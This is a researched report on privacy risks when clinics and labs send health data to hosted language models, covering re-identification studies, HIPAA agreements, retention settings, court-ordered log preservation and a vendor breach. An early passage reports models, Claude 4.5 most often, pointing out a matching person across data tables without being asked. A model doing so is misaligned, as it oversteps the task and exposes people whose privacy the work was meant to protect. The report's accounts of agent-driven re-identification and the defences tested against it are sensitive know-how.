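| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists | 9 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles | 226 |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 search histories | 10 |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations | 1 person |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 Anthropic interviews | 43 probable matches |
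| Wen and Li | 822 invented interviews | 47% to 48% for the best agents |

Three of the models that Wen and Li tested could name 15% to 28% of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training. For the six strongest agents that could search, 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high confidence were right. An attacker can therefore discard most wrong guesses by keeping only those names, which wasn't possible in the NYU attack because it chose at random.

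Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved. The table gives the average success rate of 12 agents.

| Defence | People named |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and places with Presidio | 62% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34% |
| Telling the agent not to identify anyone | 22% |

After masking, at least one agent still named the person in 85% of the interviews. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left details such as a role, a project and a length of time, which can identify someone without a name. False details worked better than masking, but some agents treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors, and false details in a patient's notes could mislead a nurse or a model.

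The privacy instruction had the largest effect on answers, but it didn't always stop the search. One version of Google's Gemini named nobody, but the right name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. An attacker running an openly available model can leave the instruction out.

A model may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appeared in both. They then asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the matching person in about 77% of these tasks and GPT-5 in about 13%. A privacy instruction cut Claude's rate to 7% but slightly lowered the quality of its work. If a research team sends a model coded patient records alongside a list of named people, the model could return a match that the team's ethics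 approval forbids.

None of these experiments used patients' notes, and most of the people in them had something public to find, such as a paper, a business or a forum profile, which many patients don't have. An agent that read u07's stripped log would have nothing to search for, but a long diary may contain searchable details. If the PULSE entry about a close friend's funeral kept the date and a town, it could lead an agent to an obituary, which would narrow the search to the mourners but not to one person. Without the date and town, the agent probably couldn't narrow the search unless other entries supplied more details.

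### Steps, heartbeats and gait

Phone and watch data can identify people without any text. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used records from 14,451 people in a US health survey who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week. The researchers totaled each person's movement in 20-minute intervals, trained a program on the Monday to Wednesday totals labeled with record numbers, and tested whether it could match the Thursday and Friday totals to the right numbers.

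| What the program had (4,720 adults, 2003–2004) | Matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Six demographic facts and movement every 20 minutes | 95% |
| Six demographic facts alone | 81% |
| Age, sex and movement every 20 minutes | 32% |
| Movement every 20 minutes alone | 6% |
| Daily movement totals alone | 0.2% |

Most of the 95% accuracy came from age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth. Movement data alone was still about 280 times as accurate as guessing at random, which would correctly identify one adult in 4,720. Both halves of the data came from the same week, and the researchers say accuracy would probably fall if fewer people appeared in both halves.

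Na and colleagues say they used nothing that Safe Harbor forbids, but their program lined up the records by weekday and clock time, which would have to be removed under a strict reading of the date rule.

Raw sensor signals are far more distinctive than 20-minute totals. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies that recognised people from sensors such as motion trackers and heart monitors. Most of the studies that reported a correct identification rate put it between 86% and 100%, and they needed recordings of only one second to five minutes. In one study, ten heartbeats were enough to pick the right person out of 33 about 96% of the time. In another, 30 seconds of wrist movement while typing identified 99% of 34 people.

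Only four of the 72 studies had more than 100 people, and the largest had 421. Chikwetu and colleagues do cite a study that reached about 95% among 40,000 patients, but it used hospital heart recordings, which are more detailed than a watch's. They also note that matching two recordings doesn't reveal anyone's name unless one of them already has a name attached.

Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, use "pseudo-reidentification" for cases where software finds a pattern that belongs to one person but nobody yet knows who that person is. Their review also cites a reported accuracy of 87% for continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear. The distinction is reassuring for a research data set with no named recordings to compare, but less so for an employer or insurer that runs its own fitness programme, because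 it may hold the named recordings.

Modifying motion data can reduce the risk of re-identification but doesn't eliminate it. *C-AAE* (2025) describes software that alters and compresses the data on the device. It lowered a re-identification score by 10 to 15 points compared with an earlier method, while a program could still recognise activities nearly as well as from the original data.

How easily u07 could be identified depends more on the form of the data than on the type of sensor. A single reading of 88 beats per minute could belong to almost anyone, and a watch that reports only beats per minute leaves out the shape of each heartbeat, which the heart-recording studies rely on. If the clinic asked a hosted model to interpret u07's electrocardiogram, it would have to send that shape. The clinic could instead measure the recording with software on its own computer and send the model only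 the results, such as "regular rhythm, 88 beats per minute".

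## What a provider's HIPAA agreement covers

If u07's clinic wants a hosted model to see real dates, places or heart recordings, it can send them under a contract instead of removing them. Choube and colleagues relied on a contract for GLOSS. They reported that their GPT-4o deployment was HIPAA compliant and that OpenAI did not keep queries for training. A participant could interpret this in several ways.

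| What a participant might conclude | Does a HIPAA agreement guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI signed a business associate agreement (BAA) | Yes, because this is the agreement HIPAA requires |
| OpenAI does not train its models on the data | Only if the permitted uses leave training out |
| OpenAI does not store the data | No, but it must return or destroy them when the agreement ends, if feasible |
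| Nobody at OpenAI reads the data | No, staff may read them for a permitted use |
| Nobody can steal the data | No, but OpenAI must protect them and report breaches |

The term "HIPAA compliant" implies a signed agreement. A statement that OpenAI does not train on a customer's data would be true of almost any API customer, with or without a HIPAA agreement, because OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in.

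### What the contract must contain

HHS lists ten things a BAA must contain and publishes optional sample wording. The table compares the main requirements with an older OpenAI agreement, apparently from November 2024 based on its version number (111124). OpenAI has changed its terms since then, and customers can download the current agreement before they accept it.

| Subject | What HIPAA requires | What OpenAI agreed to in the older version |
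|---|---|---|
| Uses | The contract sets out the permitted uses, and the supplier keeps to them | To use the data to provide the service, for its own administration and legal duties, and as the law otherwise permits |
| Security | Appropriate safeguards, including those in HIPAA's Security Rule | The same |
| Incidents | Reports of breaches, security incidents and uses outside the contract | To report them "promptly" |
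| Subcontractors | The same restrictions for any that handle the data | The same |
| Patients' requests | Help with copies, corrections and lists of disclosures | To forward requests for copies or corrections, and supply details of disclosures within ten business days |
| Inspection | Records open to HHS | The same |
| End of contract | Return or destruction of the data, if feasible | To certify on written request that it has returned or destroyed the data |

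The provisions on patients' requests and inspection come from federal regulation, *45 CFR § 164.504* (2014). OpenAI can do little about copies and corrections because its customers agree not to keep a patient's official record in the service. If u07 asks for a copy of the log, the clinic must supply it from its own files.

The agreement applies only to PHI, as HIPAA defines it. The 12 participants in GLOSS were in a university study, and if the lab was not part of an organisation that HIPAA covers, their records were not PHI. The agreement would then have added little protection, and the participants would have depended on OpenAI's ordinary terms and the lab's account settings.

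The older agreement also leaves customers to decide how much to remove. HIPAA generally expects organisations to use and disclose only the minimum PHI necessary for a task, and OpenAI's customers agreed that any PHI they sent met this standard. If a clinic sends coordinates when the model needs only a distance, that clause does not require OpenAI to object.

### Training and de-identified copies

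HIPAA has no specific rule on training language models. A supplier may use PHI only as its contract permits or the law requires, so whether it may train on PHI depends on how the contract words the permitted uses. The HHS sample contract includes an optional clause that lets a supplier use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". A supplier might argue that this covers improving its product. A clinic can prevent this argument by having the contract explicitly forbid training.

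De-identification can lead to the same result, though less obviously. HHS advises the two parties to specify whether the supplier may de-identify PHI and what it may do with the de-identified data. If the contract allows it, the supplier could remove the Safe Harbor identifiers from u07's log and keep the resulting copy. HIPAA would no longer restrict what the supplier did with that copy, including training on it or selling it. In the NYU experiment, scrubbed notes still carried weak clues to the patient's identity.

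OpenAI's older agreement does not mention de-identification, but it lets OpenAI process PHI "as otherwise permitted by applicable law". That leaves some room for dispute over whether OpenAI may make de-identified copies. The clause is not evidence that it has ever done so.

### Breaches, deletion and damages

When a subcontractor reports a breach, it tells the provider, the provider tells the clinic, and the clinic tells patient u07. HIPAA requires the provider to notify the clinic without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovering the breach. The clinic then usually has up to 60 days to notify u07, who might not hear for four months. The contract can set a shorter deadline.

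A provider doesn't have to tell a clinic about every security incident. According to HHS, it need not report a breach of data that it encrypted to the department's standard, unless the thief also got the key. OpenAI's older agreement treats failed logins, network scans and similar unsuccessful attacks as already reported. This is sensible, since a large provider presumably faces them constantly, but it means a clinic can't tell from a lack of reports how often people try to break in.

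The duty to return or destroy data begins when the contract ends, so if a clinic uses the same provider for ten years, this clause doesn't require any deletion during that time. When the contract ends, the provider may still keep data that it can't feasibly destroy, for example because another law forbids it. It must continue to protect those data and use them only for the purpose that prevented their destruction. HHS's sample agreement has an option that lets the provider keep whatever it needs for its own administration or legal duties. A court can also delay deletion, as one did with ChatGPT logs in 2025.

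OpenAI capped its liability under the older agreement at $1 million or three times what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If a hospital network paid $50,000 a year and a breach exposed 11,000 patients, the cap would be $1 million, or about $91 per patient, and the network would have to cover any further costs. The cap limits what OpenAI owes its customer, but HHS can still penalise OpenAI directly for breaking the HIPAA rules.

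### What the clinic still has to do

No US authority certifies a language model as HIPAA compliant. When asked which cloud companies offer compliant services, HHS says only that its enforcement office "does not endorse, certify, or recommend specific technology or products". A provider that calls its model HIPAA compliant therefore usually means that it will sign a business associate agreement (BAA) and that customers can use the model lawfully if they set everything up properly.

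The clinic must analyse and manage the risks of the particular service. HIPAA allows the provider to store data abroad, but the clinic must consider whether the location makes hacking more likely or the contract harder to enforce. HIPAA doesn't require the provider to let customers audit its security or see its documentation, although a customer may negotiate for either. A small clinic probably can't get these terms, so it has to rely on the provider's word and the threat of HHS penalties.

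Under the rules reproduced in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, from the law firm Bricker, a clinic violates HIPAA if it knows its model provider has a pattern of materially breaking the agreement and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop the violations. If those steps fail, the clinic must end the contract where feasible.

Sending PHI to a cloud company without a BAA violates HIPAA even if nothing goes wrong. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University settled with HHS, which had found that the university stored data about more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA. The cloud company also has duties under HIPAA in such cases, even if it signed nothing. If it did not know that the customer was storing PHI, it can defend itself by correcting the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known.

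OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which forms part of its agreement, adds a list of jobs for the customer:

- Keep PHI out of support requests, including screenshots.
- Monitor how staff use the service.
- Back up the data and secure every device that staff use.
- Don't create OpenAI accounts for patients or their families.

The first item is easy to break by accident. If GLOSS returned a strange answer about u07 and the clinic sent OpenAI a screenshot to ask why, the screenshot would fall outside the permitted uses, even though the same text had just gone to the model lawfully. The last item means that a clinic can't give u07 a login to its ChatGPT workspace. It would have to build its own app on the API, which raises the problem of IP addresses.

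### What OpenAI stores from a HIPAA customer

An organisation with an established history of API use can get a BAA from OpenAI without an enterprise contract. According to OpenAI, an administrator accepts the agreement in the account settings, and the organisation can't turn off HIPAA support there afterwards. OpenAI also says that accepting the agreement does not by itself make an application compliant.

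API customers must normally also have one of OpenAI's special retention settings. The table shows how these stood in November 2026.

| Setting | Prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs | Human review | Can a customer with a BAA use it for PHI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days, or longer in some cases | Possible | Not normally |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, apart from rare images and files | Only of those images and files | Yes |
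| Zero Data Retention | None, with the same exception | Only of those images and files | Yes |
| Safety Retention | Content that OpenAI's software flags | Possible | Yes |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted copies | Only if the law requires it | Yes |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention, the two middle settings in OpenAI's range, differ in what is stored outside the logs. With Modified Abuse Monitoring, a customer can still store content on OpenAI's servers, and the Responses API, a common way of calling the models, stores answers for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Zero Data Retention turns off this storage automatically.

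Even Zero Data Retention does not mean that nothing remains. OpenAI lists several exceptions:

- **Images.** Software scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If it flags an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. A paediatric clinic that sends photographs of a rash might conceivably trigger this by mistake.
- **Caching.** To save computing time when a customer reuses the same long text, OpenAI may store encrypted numbers calculated from the prompt on its graphics processors for up to 24 hours.
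- **Stored material.** Uploaded files, batches of requests and some other features keep data whatever the setting.
- **Outside tools.** If the model sends data to another company's server, that company's retention policy applies.

OpenAI also keeps the results of its automatic safety checks, possibly forever. These include the kind of warning, the date and a confidence score, but not the text. According to OpenAI's guide, the company can suspend a customer's access after repeated signs of serious misuse.

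The safety settings in the last two rows of the table are the larger exception. OpenAI can notify an approved customer in writing that particular models are no longer eligible for Zero Data Retention. If it then imposes Safety Retention, which it can do when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read flagged prompts. The customer can still send PHI under the same BAA. A hospital that had told patients OpenAI stored nothing would need to notice the change and correct that statement.

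OpenAI's older agreement allowed PHI only in the part of the API that processed content without saving it or logging it for people to read. If Choube and colleagues signed that version and followed it, OpenAI probably did not keep their GLOSS queries, which is better than their own sentence about training suggests. By November 2026 the terms had changed, and a lab could truthfully describe its use of the API as HIPAA compliant while OpenAI kept a month of GPS data as an uploaded file. A paper therefore needs to name the retention setting as well as the agreement.

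### Which products and features count

OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists 23 API endpoints, the addresses to which programs send different kinds of request. They include endpoints for file storage and for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model for one customer on that customer's data. The list omits the endpoints for stored conversations and for OpenAI's hosted agents. A developer could therefore take a clinic's app outside the agreement by moving it to one of the omitted endpoints, even if the prompt stayed the same.

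The agreement covers API searches of a stored copy of the web if the project has Zero Data Retention, but it doesn't cover live search. The privacy risk is that a model that reads "Larkmoor Dialysis Guest" might put the name into a search query. In its March 2026 guide, OpenAI told some ChatGPT Enterprise customers not to use web search with PHI because queries could reach other search companies. Its November list covers search in eligible workspaces, where ChatGPT uses OpenAI's own index.

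Staff can also use ChatGPT directly, where the agreement covers only some features. In an eligible workspace it covers ordinary chats, files, projects and voice, but not "improved memory", which draws on a member's past chats, or scheduled tasks triggered by an event in another app. OpenAI turns the uncovered features off by default, but an administrator can turn them on for work that doesn't involve PHI. A nurse would then have to remember which features the agreement covers before entering u07's log.

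| Provider and date | How a customer gets a BAA | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API, November 2026 | Accepts it in the account settings, or arranges it with OpenAI | 23 endpoints, normally with a special retention setting | Live web search, stored conversations, hosted agents |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT, November 2026 | Through the sales team, or in the product for individual clinicians | ChatGPT for Healthcare, for Clinicians, for government (FedRAMP) and for Enterprise with a Regulated Workspace | Free, Plus, Pro and Business accounts, and features such as improved memory |
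| Anthropic, April 2026 | After Anthropic reviews the customer's compliance details and intended use | Services it calls HIPAA-ready, including its own API and Enterprise plans | Free, Pro and Max accounts, which are consumer products |

Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* describes its case-by-case approach to approving uses. If the cancer survivors' data in PULSE had been a hospital's PHI, the researchers would have needed Anthropic's approval for that particular use before sending diary entries to its API.

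Whether Google's HIPAA agreement covers a lab's use of Gemini models depends on which Google service the lab calls. In 2025, Google Cloud's HIPAA agreement covered Vertex AI, which offers the models to companies. The terms for the unpaid version of the separate Gemini API let Google use prompts to improve its products. Google may have changed either set of terms since.

The agreement also applies only to the provider that signed it. A hospital that has a BAA with Microsoft and uses OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud needs a separate BAA to call OpenAI directly, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn.

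### When the patient uploads the record

HIPAA gives u07 the right to a copy of the clinic's records, and u07 may lawfully paste that copy into a personal ChatGPT account. HIPAA does not protect the copy there, because OpenAI is providing the service to u07 and not to the clinic. The clinic's own copy is still PHI. If the nurse pasted the same text into a personal account, OpenAI would receive the same data, but the clinic would probably be breaking HIPAA, since it has no agreement with OpenAI for that account.

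In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), the legal scholar Glenn Cohen warns that people who share medical records with AI can expose themselves to new risks. In July 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to all US users. This separate area of the consumer chatbot lets people connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI sells a similarly named product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to hospitals and covers it with a business associate agreement (BAA).

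A ChatGPT Health user relies first on OpenAI's own terms. When OpenAI announced the product in January 2026, it said it would not use health conversations to train its main models. A company can change such a policy for the future, but if it breaks a promise that is still in effect, the FTC can treat the breach as deception, as it did in the BetterHelp case.

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to many health apps outside HIPAA. The rule covers electronic records that a person controls and that can draw health information from several sources. A company that holds such records must tell users about a breach within 60 days. It must also tell the FTC and, if the breach affects at least 500 people in a state, the local media. A 2024 amendment made explicit that a breach includes a company's own unauthorised sharing as well as theft by hackers. In the first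 case under the rule, in 2023, the FTC fined GoodRx, a drug discount service, $1.5 million after alleging that it had sent users' health information to Facebook, Google and other companies.

ChatGPT Health seems to fit the definition, since it can combine medical records with data from fitness apps. It's less clear whether the rule applies to a lab result pasted into an ordinary chat. In either case, the rule mainly requires companies to tell people about breaches. It doesn't give u07 a right to have the records deleted, and it doesn't stop OpenAI from using them in ways u07 has agreed to.

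Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, requires consent before a company collects or shares health data for anything beyond the service the person asked for. A company needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the data, and people can demand that their data be deleted and sue over violations. The law treats a precise location as health data if it could reveal that someone sought care, so the coordinates of a dialysis clinic could qualify.

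u07 lives in Oregon, which has a general privacy law for larger companies instead. It requires consent to process data that reveal a health condition. Since January 2026 it has also banned the sale of location data precise enough to place someone within 1,750 feet, or about 530 metres. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so u07 could complain but not sue under it. These state laws exempt PHI, leaving the clinic's copy to HIPAA.

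A national ban on sales would remove some of this variation. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on 30 June that members of Congress want to prohibit the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. The ban was then only a proposal, so it did not protect ChatGPT users. If it became law, it would address one danger in u07's case, that a company might sell the dialysis records or the coordinates to a data broker. It would not stop the company from storing the records or using them itself, or protect them from an intruder.

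## The 2025 court order to keep ChatGPT logs

OpenAI normally deletes API prompts from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. In 2025, that exception applied for more than four months because of a court order in a copyright lawsuit.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It accuses OpenAI of training models on its articles without permission, and alleges that people can use ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. Other newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence, and in December 2024 they asked OpenAI to stop deleting them.

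In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT conversations. She asked whether the company could set aside, or anonymise, the ones that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said that it would. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

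In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider. It wrote that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, and that the publishers had given no reason to think the deleted ones would add anything. It also complained that it could no longer delete a user's chat about a relative's health condition when the user asked.

On 16 May, in a second *Order*, Wang (2025) refused OpenAI's request. She was worried that a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. If many users did that, the conversations OpenAI still had would show less copying than had taken place. She wrote that OpenAI's letter had not addressed that possibility.

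OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, and lost on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright.

### Which customers the order reached

The table follows OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

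| Product or setting | Did OpenAI keep content it would otherwise have deleted? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, including chats that users had deleted |
| ChatGPT Team, a plan for small companies | Yes |
| API on default terms | Yes |
| API with Zero Data Retention | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

Judge Wang's order of 13 May contained none of these exemptions. At a hearing two weeks later, she clarified that it did not cover Enterprise. OpenAI said it had nothing to preserve for Zero Data Retention customers because it never stored their prompts. OpenAI did not mention Modified Abuse Monitoring, which lets customers store answers, and the order probably covered any answers stored that way.

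The case for including the API in the order was weak. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that API customers can't choose individual logs to delete under the 30-day policy, so they couldn't selectively delete evidence of what they had done. It also doubted that any developer would use the API to read newspapers. Judge Wang still kept the API under the order, and OpenAI preserved text prompts and answers from it.

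The publishers and OpenAI eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) sets out their agreement, which has two exceptions. OpenAI must keep preserving the logs of accounts connected with about 90 web domains, most of them news sites. It must also keep the logs it had already preserved, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

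In October 2025 OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September. It presumably starts in April because prompts sent in mid-April were just reaching their 30-day limit when the order arrived. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and that it would not give the data to anyone "at this time". OpenAI gave no date for deleting it.

### A study that had scrubbed its prompts

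Suppose a US lab sent scrubbed phone logs to the API on 1 June 2025 under default terms. OpenAI would normally have deleted them by about 1 July, but it still had them in October. This did not break OpenAI's terms, which include the legal exception. But if the lab's consent form said only that the provider deletes everything within 30 days, the lab had misinformed its participants, and it could not fix this by asking for the logs back.

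The order caused more text to accumulate in the logs, though the text itself was no easier to identify than before. Under a 30-day limit, prompts about participant u010 from May and August would never have been in the logs together. Under the order they were, and the stable code would connect them. Longer retention also allows time for better matching tools to be developed, and language-model agents can already name some people from scrubbed text.

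The order could leave scrubbed data less protected than identifiable data. OpenAI's older HIPAA agreement allowed identifiable data only in the parts of the API that saved nothing, so if a clinic had sent real names under that agreement, OpenAI would have had nothing to preserve. But if a lab had removed the names and used the default terms because it needed no such agreement, OpenAI would have kept its prompts for months.

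The order did not cover prompts that a study sent under Zero Data Retention, but the lab should still record when the setting took effect and which features it used, because the setting does not cover uploaded files. The European exception depends on where a request came from, so it would not reliably help a study with European participants. If a server in Ohio forwards the prompts of patients in Lyon, OpenAI would probably see a request from Ohio.

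### Twenty million conversations

Besides having the logs kept, the publishers wanted to read some of them. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. They later asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. The law firm Anderson Kill describes the sample as consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, without deleted chats, temporary chats or Enterprise logs. It contained no API prompts, so studies that used the API were not exposed, but it could have included a patient's note that a nurse had pasted into a free account.

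In August, OpenAI began retrieving the conversations and using software to de-identify them. It expected the two sides to search the de-identified text for passages relevant to the lawsuit. In October the publishers asked for the whole sample, and in November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it.

In a memorandum of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) objected that its scrubbing process removed names, contact information and numeric identifiers, but was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as details of a user's finances or immigration status. By the same logic, if someone had asked ChatGPT about their kidney failure in 2024, the process would remove their name and phone number from the record but not the illness. On its public page about the lawsuit, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI describes the process as meant to mask personal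 identifiers "and other private information". That is a broader claim than it made to the court, though it may have changed the software in between.

OpenAI also proposed a less intrusive method:

1. Search the 20 million conversations for chosen terms, and for runs of words that also appear in the publishers' articles.
2. Hand over only the conversations that match. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant in this way, which would be between 200 and 1,200 of the 20 million.
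3. Study the rest through labels and other metadata, without anyone reading the text.

Judge Wang considered all 20 million chats relevant. Those that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence because they showed what else people use ChatGPT for. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but, relying on the chats' de-identification, found that producing them would place little burden on OpenAI or its users.

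OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about consistency. Judge Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, which the newspaper claimed were covered by the protection journalists have for their sources. OpenAI's users were not parties to the case and had no chance to claim protection for their chats.

Judge Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He had to decide whether Judge Wang had made a clear error or misapplied the law, which is a stricter test than whether another judge might have struck the balance differently. As quoted in Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he held that she did not have to explain why she had rejected the search-term proposal, because she had adequately explained why she wanted the whole sample.

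A Times spokesperson told Fox News that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", because OpenAI had anonymised the chats itself and a protective order covered them. The protective order seems to me the stronger reason. The readers are lawyers and experts working under court supervision, and OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Those conditions are much closer to a secure research environment than to a public release. But if just one conversation in 10,000 contained enough to identify its writer, that would be 2,000 people. Outsiders can't test the masking because the data are confidential.

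### What the publishers asked for next

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymised conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. The two sides were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential conference that week. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from repeating protected text.

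In July the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence (*New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports an allegation that the sample OpenAI delivered in December contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. If so, the redaction software had the same fault as the clinical filters that delete medically important words. Heavy redaction would also have protected users better than OpenAI's objections suggested.

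The publishers' other allegation is that OpenAI had built a collection of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the Times sued, and had used it internally to measure copying. Such a collection could outlast the original chats, because once a company has cut the link between a chat and an account, a user's request to delete the chat may no longer remove the copy. OpenAI has disputed similar accusations.

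By 2 November 2026, the publishers were claiming infringement of 10.8 million works and waiting for a summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Orders against other providers

A California court also required Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts and answers, in a copyright suit brought by the music publisher Concord. Judge Wang cited that order as a precedent. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered the sample voluntarily and that the California court therefore never had to weigh users' privacy.

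Two copyright cases establish that a US court can override a deletion schedule, but not how often this happens. They are also a poor guide to a lawsuit over one patient, in which a lawyer might want one person's prompts instead of a large anonymous sample. A company that faces no such suit could go on deleting prompts on time for years. The exposure comes from storing prompts at all. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI on this point, arguing that if companies cared about privacy, they would not collect all this data in the first place.

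### The breach at Mixpanel

While OpenAI was fighting the order for 20 million conversations, attackers obtained some of its customers' details from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. Mixpanel recorded how people used platform.openai.com, where developers manage their API accounts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), the attackers got in with a phishing text message. Mixpanel detected them on 8 November 2025.

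OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) puts the discovery a day later. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the stolen data set on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. The data set may have included:

- the account holder's name and email address
- an approximate location (city, state and country) taken from the browser
- the browser, the operating system and the websites that had referred the user
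- organisation or user ID numbers

OpenAI said no prompts, answers, API usage data, passwords, API keys or payment details leaked in the Mixpanel breach. In December it added that the breach also affected a few ChatGPT users who had filed help tickets or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

If Larkmoor had an API account, the stolen file might have contained the name of the staff member who ran it and shown that the clinic used OpenAI. It would not have contained anything about u07 unless the clinic had broken OpenAI's rule against creating accounts for patients. Zero Data Retention would have made no difference, because it covers prompts and answers, not the account holder's profile.

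The intruder entered a company that held no prompts, so the breach is not evidence of how well OpenAI protects them. But it does give an attacker a list of useful targets for phishing, which OpenAI warned customers to expect. A developer who fell for a phishing message could give away the login to an account that holds uploaded files of patient data. A clinic could limit the damage by deleting those files after each job and requiring a second proof of identity at login.
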